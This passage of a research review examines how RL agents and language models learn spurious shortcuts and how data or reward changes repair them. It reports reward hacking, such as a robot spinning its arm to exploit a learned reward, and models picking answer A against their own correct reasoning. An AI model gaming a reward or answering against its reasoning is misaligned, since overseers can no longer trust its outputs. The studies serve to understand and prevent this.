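A reinforcement learning agent can fail to discover which correlations are false, even though it chooses its own actions. Ding and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that controls neither the time of day nor the number of other cars, so it may never encounter heavy traffic at night, no matter how widely it explores.

Their method builds the missing combinations from recorded data. It picks one coordinate $i$ of a state $s_t$, such as brightness, and replaces its value with one from another recorded state $s_k$. To choose that state, it maximizes

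$$\frac{(s_t^i-s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j\ne i}(s_t^j-s_k^j)^2}$$

The fraction is large when the two states differ greatly in coordinate $i$ but little in everything else. In the driving example, the method could give a state with heavy daytime traffic nighttime brightness. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward. A penalty on unnecessary connections between variables discourages the model from relying on the old correlation. The policy trains on a mixture of recorded and altered data.

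Ding and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. They scaled the results so that 1 is the reward an ordinary agent earns in its training environment. When the correlation shifted, the ordinary agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81, depending on the task, while the new method scored between 0.61 and 1.04. On the driving task with brightness and traffic, the ordinary agent scored 0.56 and the new method scored 0.99. In the original environments, the new method still scored at least 0.92 on every task.

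Training for general robustness to noise did not substitute for the method. On the shifted version of one driving task, an agent trained with random Gaussian noise in its states scored 0.47, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary agent. The method worked well when 20 to 70 percent of the data was altered, but it gave no protection at 1 percent, and performance fell in both the original and the shifted environments above 80 percent.

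Swapping coordinates can also break real causal links, and the experiments covered only states described by a few variables. Another risk is that the rewards for the altered examples are predicted rather than observed. If the model predicts them badly, the agent trains on wrong rewards, even though the original data, while confounded, had correct ones.

### Rewards learned from robot comparisons

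In the games and mazes above, the original reward was correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) instead studied simulated robots that learned from a reward model fitted to preference comparisons. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

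The researchers trained an expert on the true reward and mixed random actions into its behavior to get rollouts of varying quality. They then used the true reward to label the better rollout in each pair, fitted a reward model to 52,326 pairs, and trained a new policy on the model's scores. The table compares this policy with one trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
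|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the worse policy higher than the better one. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not from poor optimization.

The Reacher robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. In the comparison data, joint speed correlated slightly with reward, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. This did little harm on the recorded movements, but the new policy could raise its score by spinning the arm far faster than it had ever moved in the data. The same model correctly ranked successful rollouts above those in which the arm only folded.

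In Reacher, joint speed and the joint angles are among the *distractor features*, inputs that the true reward does not use. Removing all of these features drastically improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them changes the reward model's inputs without changing the comparisons, but a developer can do this only if they know which inputs are irrelevant.

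It did not help in Feeding, where the main misleading correlation involved a feature that matters, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Let $d$ be one coordinate of this position, negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. A reward for being close should increase with $-|d|$. In front of the mouth, $-|d|$ equals $d$, so approaches from the front are consistent with both a reward for closeness and a reward for moving backwards. Most recorded rollouts approached from the front, and the reward model learned to favor moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Deleting the spoon's position would remove information needed for the task, so the comparisons should instead include more rollouts in which the spoon goes too far.

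Adding more data of the same kind gave mixed results. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 5.7 to 43.7 and then 60.3 percent. In Reacher it rose only from 4.0 to 10.0 percent, and the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Success in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3 percent. Performance on that task improved greatly when the researchers gave the reward model an input indicating whether the robot had successfully scratched the spot, which the model had failed to infer from positions and forces.

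Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to the data. They trained a classifier to recognize behavior unlike that in the comparisons and reduced the reward for such behavior. Performance got even worse, apparently because the policy could now exploit errors in the penalty as well. In a preliminary test of changing the data, they repeatedly sampled rollouts from the latest policy, added comparisons that included them, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds the policy still performed poorly, although the reward model had a very low test error.

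### Choosing which rollouts to compare

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) selected the comparisons more deliberately in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of their six gridworld tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If most rollouts go straight to the goal and stop there, a reward model can learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere. Rollouts that stop away from the goal expose this error. One task includes obstacles that can randomly block the agent, partly to make such rollouts more likely.

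Their algorithm, IMPEC, keeps a list of rollouts ranked from best to worst. Its reward model represents many plausible settings of its parameters instead of a single one. To pick the next rollout, the algorithm estimates how much its rank would reduce the uncertainty about those parameters:

$$I(\theta;\psi_\xi\mid T,\xi)=H(\theta\mid T,\xi)-H(\theta\mid\psi_\xi,T,\xi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $T$ is the current list, $\xi$ is the candidate rollout, $\psi_\xi$ is its rank and $H$ measures uncertainty. For example, a rollout might end with still water in the wrong cell. If some plausible reward models rank it near the top and others near the bottom, learning its true rank rules out many of them.

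A person then places the rollout by comparing it with others in the list. If the person makes no errors, six comparisons are enough to place a new rollout among 63 ranked ones, and its position implies a preference or a tie between it and each of the 63. But a single wrong answer could misplace the rollout and create many wrong labels. The researchers kept noise fairly low and acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to it.

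IMPEC raised the average return from 12.90 to 18.13 in the simplest water task and from 8.70 to 17.65 in one with lava, using the same number of comparisons. Returns rose mainly because the reward model learned the spurious feature in fewer runs. The gain was small in a task of fetching keys, and every method did poorly in one where the agent had to find a door. Each result covers only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. IMPEC also selects from an existing collection of rollouts, so it cannot help if none of them separates the goal from the spurious feature.

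### What carries over to language models

Large language models can show the same basic failure as small agents trained on games. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $j+o-6$. Each example had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. When they then asked it to evaluate $6+2$, it asked "What's 6?" The examples had left open whether it should always ask a question first. This happened without reinforcement learning, so it shows that a language model can follow a confounded pattern, but not how often reinforcement learning leads a model to do so. The always-A questions are more similar to CoinRun.

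The thresholds are much less likely to carry over to language models. The share of distinguishing levels that ordinary sampling needed varied about tenfold across the three mazes, even though the environments were similar and the agents had the same architecture. A language model also starts with habits and abilities from pretraining, which could make either the task or the shortcut easier to learn. These experiments also don't show how common the failure is, because researchers designed many of them to produce it, as Shah and colleagues note of their own examples.

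Some of the repairs also depend on features of the simulations. Ding and colleagues can swap brightness because it is a separate variable, but no single variable in a text controls its tone or writing style. Regret-based training needs a supply of new situations, a correct reward in each and an estimate of the best possible return. Multiple-choice math nearly meets these conditions, since a program can reorder the options and update the answer key, and the best possible reward is known. For open-ended requests, the developer would have to generate suitable prompts and rely on a judge or reward model that may be wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* argues that more capable systems should also be better at finding situations with high regret, but tests this only with small agents in grid mazes.

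## Language models trained on planted shortcuts, with the data changed

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in a language model's training data, then change the data and check whether the model drops the shortcut. The always-A questions are the most direct test of this with reinforcement learning. Other experiments trained models on fixed responses or labels instead of rewards. In one of them, small models did worst on balanced data.

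### The answer-position experiment

Mishra and colleagues trained ten models: five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), three Llama 3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion) and two Gemma 3 models (1 and 4 billion). They ran GRPO on each model separately with the shuffled questions and the always-A version, using three random seeds. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct option in a random position. They recorded accuracy and the *A-rate*, the share of questions on which a model chose A.

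Training had three stages. The models first answered with only a letter, then gave a letter followed by reasoning, and finally wrote the reasoning before the letter. In the first two stages, the models had to choose a letter without first writing any calculation. This may have made the position rule easier to learn, since choosing A requires no calculation.

Always-A training led many of the smaller models to choose A on more than 90 percent of questions. After shuffled training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67 percent and chose A on 33 percent of questions. After always-A training, it scored about 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and chose A on 99 percent of questions. For Llama 3.1-8B, the confound cut accuracy from 82 to 31 percent and raised the share of A answers from 26 to 94 percent.

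The Llama figures suggest that the model could still do the math. If A was correct on a quarter of the test questions and the model chose it on all of those, they account for 25 of its 31 points of accuracy. The other 6 points must come from the 6 percent of questions on which it chose another letter, so it was right on nearly all of them.

The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy and low A-rates after the same training. Size alone does not explain this, because Llama 3.1-8B collapsed despite being slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B. One possible reason is that a model that already solves nearly every question has little reward left to gain from picking A. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation. They conclude that developers have to measure susceptibility during training instead of inferring it from the original model's accuracy.

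The A-rate of susceptible models on shuffled validation questions rose quickly during always-A training, so the habit was not simply a preference they already had. The timing of the rise and the final A-rate varied between models and between seeds.

### Correct reasoning, wrong letter

To check whether always-A training had destroyed the models' arithmetic, Mishra and colleagues counted the test questions on which the reasoning reached the correct value but the model chose the wrong option, which they call *reasoning-answer decoupling*. If the arithmetic had been destroyed, most wrong choices would follow wrong calculations. They measured decoupling in two ways. A program compared the last number in the reasoning with the answer key, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution.

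The table shows the percentage of test questions with decoupling for seven of the ten models. "Repaired" models went through always-A training, then trained for 200 more steps on shuffled questions.

| Model | Number check: shuffled | Always-A | Repaired | Judge: shuffled | Always-A | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 17.8 | 11.4 | 42.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
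| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.2 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 29.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 5.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 31.1 | 26.9 | 28.6 |

A model that always picks A can show decoupling on at most about three-quarters of the questions, because A is correct on the rest. By the judge's count, Qwen2.5-3B came close to this limit.

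The two methods give quite different rates of decoupling. For Qwen2.5-3B after always-A training, the judge flagged more than three times as many cases as the number check. The number check can miss a case if the reasoning states the right value and then ends on another number. The judge may count too many, since it flagged decoupling on 31 percent of questions for Gemma 3-1B even after shuffled training. Both methods still show a clear increase in decoupling for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B.

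In these cases, the models reasoned honestly and picked A regardless. The reward checked only the letter and the format, so it gave them no incentive to bend the reasoning towards A. Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the letter would change that, and these results don't show whether the reasoning would then stay honest.

### The habit outside math

Mishra and colleagues also gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, with ten each from high school biology, high school chemistry, college computer science, formal logic and management. None of the models had trained on MMLU questions in this experiment.

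Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 24 to 32 percent of these questions after shuffled math training, depending on the seed, and on 72 to 80 percent after always-A training. For one seed of Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 34 percent after shuffled training and 82 percent after always-A. One seed of Llama 3.2-3B reached 74 percent. These models had learned a rule about answer positions that they also applied to questions with no arithmetic.

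### Balancing the data afterwards

Mishra and colleagues tried to repair the always-A models by training them for 200 more steps on shuffled questions, with the same reward. On math, decoupling almost disappeared in Qwen2.5-3B by both measures. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved less, and its results varied widely between seeds.

The habit was more persistent on MMLU. After the repair, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B seeds still chose A on about 84 percent of the questions, at least as often as the always-A models. Two Llama 3.2-3B seeds chose A on 76 and 72 percent. For that model, the number check found decoupling on only 0.7 percent of math questions after the repair, so a developer who relied on this check could have missed the remaining habit.

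Results were similar on the earlier prompt that offered a choice between honest work and killing people for money. The repaired Qwen2.5-1.5B still picked the harmful option in 70 percent of samples when it was listed as A, down from 84 percent before the repair, but never picked it when it was listed as B.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, balancing the data from the start gave A-rates of 24 to 32 percent on MMLU, while balancing it afterwards left two seeds at about 84 percent. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because even with only 50 questions, a rate of 84 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 71 to 92 percent.

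The comparison does not show that late balancing must fail. The repaired models had only 200 steps of shuffled training, while the models trained on shuffled questions from the start never learned the habit. A longer repair, or one that included shuffled questions from other subjects, might have removed more of the habit. Progress may also have been slow at first because few groups of rollouts would have contained a correct choice of another letter.

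The reward may also do little to stop the model from falling back on A. On a shuffled question that the model can't solve, picking A earns a quarter of the reward on average, the same as picking any other letter, so training on such questions neither creates a preference for A nor removes an existing one. This could explain why the habit persists on unfamiliar subjects, where the model is more often unsure, but Mishra and colleagues did not test it. One way to check would be to compare how often the model picks A on questions it can and can't solve.

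### What the experiment leaves open

With 135 test questions, the margin of error on a single run's accuracy is up to about 8 points. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell by far more than this, but differences of a few points between the resistant models could be due to chance. The MMLU test is even smaller, and Mishra and colleagues treat its result as showing only the direction of the effect.

Mishra and colleagues also studied only one confound, an extreme case in which every correct answer was at A. Weaker confounding can have much less effect. In the tool-use experiments of Yang and colleagues, which had one run per setting, the planted tag raised needless searches on one set of math problems by about 12 points at a correlation of 80 percent and had no such effect at 70 percent. Mishra and colleagues did not test any reward-level fix either, so their results can't show whether changing the data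 works better than changing the reward.

Shuffling removes only the position cue, and other cues may remain. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports on classifiers that learned to pick correct options without seeing the questions. Such a classifier got 87 percent right on the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag and 93 percent on GoldenSwag, a filtered version of it. The paper suggests that options written by language models may make the problem worse. A language model also wrote the wrong options in the always-A experiment, for both the training and test questions. If those options had a recognizable style, a model could exploit it on shuffled questions without the test revealing it.

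### How many counterexamples fine-tuning needs

In an older experiment, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) measured how many examples without the spurious correlation a language model needs to avoid relying on it (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*). They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt contained a *target feature* and negative text if it did not. They paired each target feature with a spurious one. In one task, the target feature was the word "film" instead of "movie" in a short prefix, and the spurious feature was the word "A" at the start.

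They expected the model to rely on whichever feature it could detect more easily. To measure ease of detection, they trained a small classifier to detect each feature from the model's internal representations and computed the *minimum description length* (MDL), roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the classifier's help. MDL is low when the classifier learns the feature quickly. If the ratio $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$ is below 1, the spurious feature $s$ is easier to detect than the target $t$.

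The spurious feature appeared without the target in a share $p$ of the training prompts. Half of the other prompts contained both features, and half contained neither. The table shows how large $p$ had to be for the model to earn high reward on new prompts with only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL ratio | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1 percent |
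| A rating of 6 or more out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5 percent |
| An even number of spaces | A hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50 percent |

The film task needed only about 250 counterexamples among 24,576 prompts. When the roles in the last task were reversed, so that the hyphen was the target, the model learned the right feature without any counterexamples. The safe share of counterexamples therefore depends on how easily the model detects each feature as well as on the strength of the correlation.

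The result for counting spaces is less encouraging than it looks in the table. At $p=0.5$, half the prompts have only the spurious feature, a quarter have both features and a quarter have neither. The target is therefore absent from 75 percent of prompts, and a model that always writes negative text gives the right kind of response to all of them, including every prompt with only the spurious feature. Cruz and colleagues saw reward drop sharply on prompts with both features. They suggest that the model had learned to act as if the target were never present, which would mean it had stopped following the hyphen without learning to count spaces.

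The training data also never included the target without the spurious feature. In most tasks where the target was hard to detect, the models did poorly on such prompts, even after seeing many examples of the spurious feature without the target. Adding only one kind of counterexample can therefore fail to teach the other case. Shuffling the answers to multiple-choice questions avoids this because it moves correct answers away from A and puts wrong ones there.

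These experiments used small models from an earlier generation and tested one spurious feature at a time. Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only runs in which fine-tuning partly succeeded.

### Training on fixed responses

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested planted patterns on larger models, including Llama 3.1-70B. They did not use online reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates new responses and receives a reward for each. Their three methods learned from a fixed collection of responses:

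- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.
- *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
- *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO) learns from individual responses labeled as good or bad.

The researchers planted nine patterns in question answering, math and instruction-following data, each affecting either 10 or 90 percent of the examples. In one set, the preferred answers included dates that the questions did not require, while the rejected answers had none. The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary test questions for five of the patterns, averaged over three models. The first number in each cell is the accuracy when the pattern affected 10 percent of the examples, and the second is the accuracy when it affected 90 percent.

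| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage: the preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Questions about a passage: answers found only in its last 70 percent | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a passage: answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Math: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
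| Math: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |

Accuracy fell most for SFT when 90 percent of the preferred responses were "no answer". A model that imitates these responses learns not to answer, which is different from learning a feature that merely accompanies correct answers. The date and common-word patterns had little effect, and SFT scored 10 points higher on math when more of the correct answers were between 1 and 5. In Shuieh and colleagues' example of this last pattern, the problem includes an extra division to bring the answer into range, so the altered problems may have provided useful practice.

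DPO's accuracy changed little between the two versions of the data. On questions about a passage, it scored between 28 and 31 percent in every condition. DPO may have been robust to the patterns, or it may have learned little from the data. Scores from before training would help distinguish these explanations.

Reducing a pattern from 90 to 10 percent leaves fewer preferred answers with dates, so the pattern affects fewer comparisons, but this alone does not balance the data. There may still be no rejected answers with dates, and a developer who wants to break the correlation would have to add some.

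### When balanced data gives the worst result

People balance data on the assumption that a model will learn the task once the shortcut stops working. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a case where this assumption fails. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to say whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest integer was odd or even. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 2, both the sum and the largest number are even, so the shortcut works. Changing the 2 to a 1 makes the sum odd, so the shortcut fails.

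They varied the share $r$ of training examples on which the shortcut gave the correct answer. At $r=0.5$, as in balanced data, the shortcut was no better than guessing. They tested each model on 2,048 examples where the shortcut always failed and counted a run as successful if the model got all of them right at any checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of successful runs out of 30. Attention heads are the components that determine how much each position in the input contributes to the model's calculation.

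| Model | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Two layers, one head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |

More confounding helped the two-layer models and generally hurt the one-layer models. Chou and Hoang attribute the gain to *shortcut saturation*, in which a model first learns the shortcut and becomes confident on the examples where it works. Those examples then change the model little, but the exceptions still produce large errors, and a model with enough capacity can learn the true rule from them.

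A simple calculation shows how the exceptions gain influence. Suppose a model uses only the shortcut. At $r=0.9$, it minimizes its average loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the model's output is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. This is 0.1 when the shortcut works and 0.9 when it fails, so each exception has nine times as much influence:

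$$\frac{|g_{\text{exception}}|}{|g_{\text{consistent}}|}=\frac{r}{1-r}$$

But exceptions are also nine times rarer, so the two groups' total gradients cancel, and a model that can't represent the difference between the groups keeps using the shortcut. At $r=0.9$, the measured ratio was 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head models, close to the nine at which the gradients cancel. In the two-layer, two-head models it averaged 16.8 but varied widely between runs. At $r=0.5$, it was about 1 in both.

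### Following the shortcut or failing to learn the rule

A model could fail because it followed the shortcut or because it learned neither rule. Chou and Hoang's measurements suggest that the two-layer, two-head models trained on balanced data learned neither. At the end of training, these models gave the largest number only about 8 percent of their attention on average. One-layer, one-head models at $r=0.9$, which failed because they followed the shortcut, gave it 99 percent. Balancing the data had therefore prevented the shortcut from forming, but the larger models still hadn't learned to compute the sum's parity.

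A model that follows the shortcut needs examples where the shortcut fails, but a model that has learned neither rule already has such examples and may need a task that is easier to learn. Chou and Hoang found that the task's difficulty made a large difference. When they drew the integers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, the two-layer, two-head models succeeded in all ten runs at every value of $r$, including on balanced data.

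The shortcut may also have helped because it shared a step with the task. A model has to tell whether one number is odd or even to use the shortcut, and whether each of the five is odd or even to apply the true rule. In the successful models at $r=0.9$, the attention heads already encoded odd and even strongly when the shortcut was at its peak, but this encoding stayed weak on balanced data. The other shortcuts that Chou and Hoang tested also applied part of the true calculation to a single number. Always picking A shares no step with solving a math problem, so learning it would not provide a useful first step. This explanation is speculative, and Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for saturation as correlational.

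Model size also had an inconsistent effect. In one task with three possible labels, a one-layer model succeeded in 50 percent of runs at its best setting, while no two-layer model did so in more than 27 percent. Some successes did not last. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs at $r=0.9$ reached a perfect score, but 15 later returned to near-shortcut performance. Chou and Hoang did not test reweighting, Group DRO or subsampling, so they can't say how these methods would compare with leaving the data imbalanced.

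Their models learned from labels, so the result is hard to apply to reinforcement learning. When a supervised model gets an exception wrong, the label still supplies the correct answer and produces a large gradient. In GRPO, a model that follows the shortcut in every rollout gets no reward signal from the exception. Exceptions would therefore lose their influence at the point where saturation is supposed to increase it.

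Pretrained language models also start with much of the ability that Chou and Hoang's models had to learn from scratch. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, models given shuffled training from the start could solve many of the math problems, but some models that learned the shortcut first developed a habit that 200 steps of balanced training did not remove.

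## Language models trained on planted shortcuts, with the reward changed

In an experiment on web searches, a penalty for needless tool calls almost eliminated a planted shortcut. Weakening the correlation in the training data without changing the reward worked about as well. The other main way of changing the reward, adding a consistency reward, has less direct evidence because researchers have mostly tested it on data without a planted shortcut.

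### A cue that triggers web searches

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. The 1,000 training questions were split evenly between factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, where searching helps, and DeepMath problems, where running code helps. In each run, they attached one cue to every factual question and to none of the math problems. They trained with GRPO for 30 steps, about two passes through the data, using eight rollouts per question and rewarding only the final answer.

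The three cues were a line resembling a label from a web index, the REFERENCE tag, and an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. None of them indicates whether a question needs a search. After training, the researchers gave the model math problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. The table shows these search rates in percent, first for the original reward and then for a reward with the judge's penalty.

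| Cue | Test problems | Original reward: with cue | Without cue | Penalty added: with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | DeepMath | 22.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Web-index line | GSM8K | 40.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| REFERENCE tag | DeepMath | 9.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| REFERENCE tag | GSM8K | 21.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 23.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
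| Answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Under the original reward, the web-index line raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points, although the model had not trained on GSM8K. In models trained without a cue, adding one at test time raised the rate by at most 1.8 points.

This habit would not reliably show up in the model's accuracy. The model got 83.0 percent of the GSM8K problems right with the web-index line and 84.4 percent without it. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 percent to 81.6 percent.

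### Skill and the meaning of the cue

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They attached code-related cues, such as the header of a Jupyter notebook cell, to the math problems and looked for needless Python calls on factual questions. The notebook header and a CODE tag changed the rate of Python calls on Natural Questions by less than 1 point. A line used to launch Python scripts raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised the rate by 4.1 points in a model trained without cues.

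The researchers attribute the difference to how well the model learned each task. Validation accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while accuracy on math stayed between 45 and 50 percent. This explanation fits the way GRPO works. If rollouts that search are more often correct, GRPO reinforces searching on prompts that contain the cue. If running code makes little difference to the reward, GRPO does not reinforce the use of Python on cued prompts to a comparable degree.

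The cue's meaning mattered too. When the researchers attached the code-related cues to factual questions, the model learned the task but barely linked the cues to searching. Searches on math problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

The evidence about skill is weaker because the model learned the factual-question task but not the math task. The two tasks also differ in many other ways, as do web search and Python. Adding search-related cues to math problems did not show whether skill or one of these other differences explained the results, because the model had not learned the math task and the cues did not suit Python. A better test would train the model until its math improved, then check whether a code-related cue triggered Python calls.

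Some of the most capable models resisted the shortcut in the answer-position experiment, but this does not contradict the result with the search cue. A model can always pick A without solving the problem, whereas the search shortcut may require some competence with the tool because the cue triggers a skill the model has learned.

### What the penalty achieved

Searches on math problems fell to almost zero for all three cues when the reward included a penalty of 0.5 for each call that the judge, GPT-5 Nano, considered unnecessary. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with a cue was between 91.8 and 92.8 percent with the penalty, compared with between 81.6 and 86.4 percent without it.

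Each setting had only one training run, but the drop in searches was large and occurred with every cue, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that the researchers report the penalty's results only for math. The penalized models searched on at most 0.3 percent of math problems, with or without a cue. They may have learned to search only when necessary, or may have stopped searching altogether. Search rates and accuracy on factual questions would show which happened.

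A model could have good reason to stop searching. GPT-5 Nano judges what a competent model would need, and it might assume that such a model can recall a fact that the 7-billion-parameter agent has to look up.

A rough calculation suggests that the model would get more reward by never searching if the judge wrongly rejected more than 60 percent of useful searches. Accuracy on Natural Questions was about 25 percent before training and 55 percent after training without a cue. If these were the success rates without and with one search, searching would add 0.30 to the expected reward for correctness. The expected penalty is 0.5 times the chance that the judge rejects the search, so it would cancel that gain at a rejection rate of 60 percent. With two searches per question, the limit would be 30 percent. The untrained model could also search, so its accuracy only approximates performance without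 the tool.

### Weakening the correlation instead

Yang and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the original reward. They changed what share of the training examples with the answer-tag instruction were factual questions. At 70 percent, the other 30 percent were math problems. The table shows how many percentage points the instruction then added to the search rate on math problems.

| Share of cued examples that were factual | DeepMath | GSM8K |
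|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90 percent | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80 percent | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70 percent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 percent | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50 percent | +2.1 | +0.7 |

At 70 percent, the data change removed the cue's effect as completely as the penalty did on fully confounded data. The cutoff is uncertain because the sweep covers one cue, with one run per setting.

A developer can add the cue to math problems only if they know what it is. Using the judge doesn't require knowing the cue, but the developer has to suspect that the model is making needless tool calls and pay to have each call judged.

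### Rewarding answers that follow from the reasoning

In the always-A experiment, many models reasoned to one option but chose another. Consistency rewards target this mismatch, which also occurs without a planted shortcut. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) sampled several answers after each piece of reasoning in two vision tasks. In about 25 percent of cases, the answer's advantage had the opposite sign from the advantage of the reasoning that led to it. In those cases, GRPO would reinforce below-average reasoning or discourage above-average reasoning.

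A lucky guess causes a similar problem. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a correct guess receives the same advantage as a correct answer based on reasoning. If $n^+$ rollouts in a group are correct and $n^-$ are wrong, each correct one gets

$$\hat A^+=\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$$

A lone correct answer among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87, even though random guessing among four options would produce four correct answers on average. SignBalance instead gives every correct rollout the same advantage. It raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight math benchmarks from 34.2 to 36.6 percent, mostly through gains on benchmarks with few possible answers. But it still reinforces lucky guesses, so it cannot by itself distinguish a model that solves the problems from one that always picks A.

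A consistency reward scores the link between the reasoning and the answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a judge with a rubric. Part of the rubric awards 0.4 points if every conclusion in the answer follows from the reasoning, 0.2 if there are small gaps and 0 if the two conflict. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) instead has a verifier model predict the answer from the question and the reasoning.

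Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, use the probability that a second model assigns to the answer. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and a program scores their accuracy and format.
2. The method selects the responses whose accuracy is at least the group average. With right-or-wrong answers, these are the correct ones.
3. A reference model reads the question and the reasoning of each selected response. The method records the average probability that this model gives to the tokens of the policy's answer, and caps it at 0.95.
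4. A selected response counts as consistent if its probability is above the average for the selected responses, or no more than 0.01 below it.
5. Each consistent response gets a bonus of 0.5 times its accuracy score.
6. GRPO computes advantages from the total rewards.

Suppose four responses are correct and the reference model gives their answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the first two responses get a reward of 1.5 and the other two get 1, ignoring the format score. Wrong answers never get the bonus, which prevents the method from rewarding reasoning that consistently leads to a wrong answer.

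The reference model starts as a copy of the policy and follows it slowly. Every ten steps, its parameters become a weighted average of their old values (99.5 percent) and the policy's current values (0.5 percent). GRPO-CARE also removes the usual KL penalty.

### How much the consistency bonus added

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on 6,000 questions about videos of everyday tasks. The model had to choose the next action, such as turning off a tap after washing something. The table shows accuracy on familiar kinds of video, on videos from new kitchens, and on new kinds of task. The last column gives the percentage of responses whose reasoning GPT-4.1 rated as sufficient support for the answer.

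| Training | Familiar setting | New kitchens | New tasks | Consistent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
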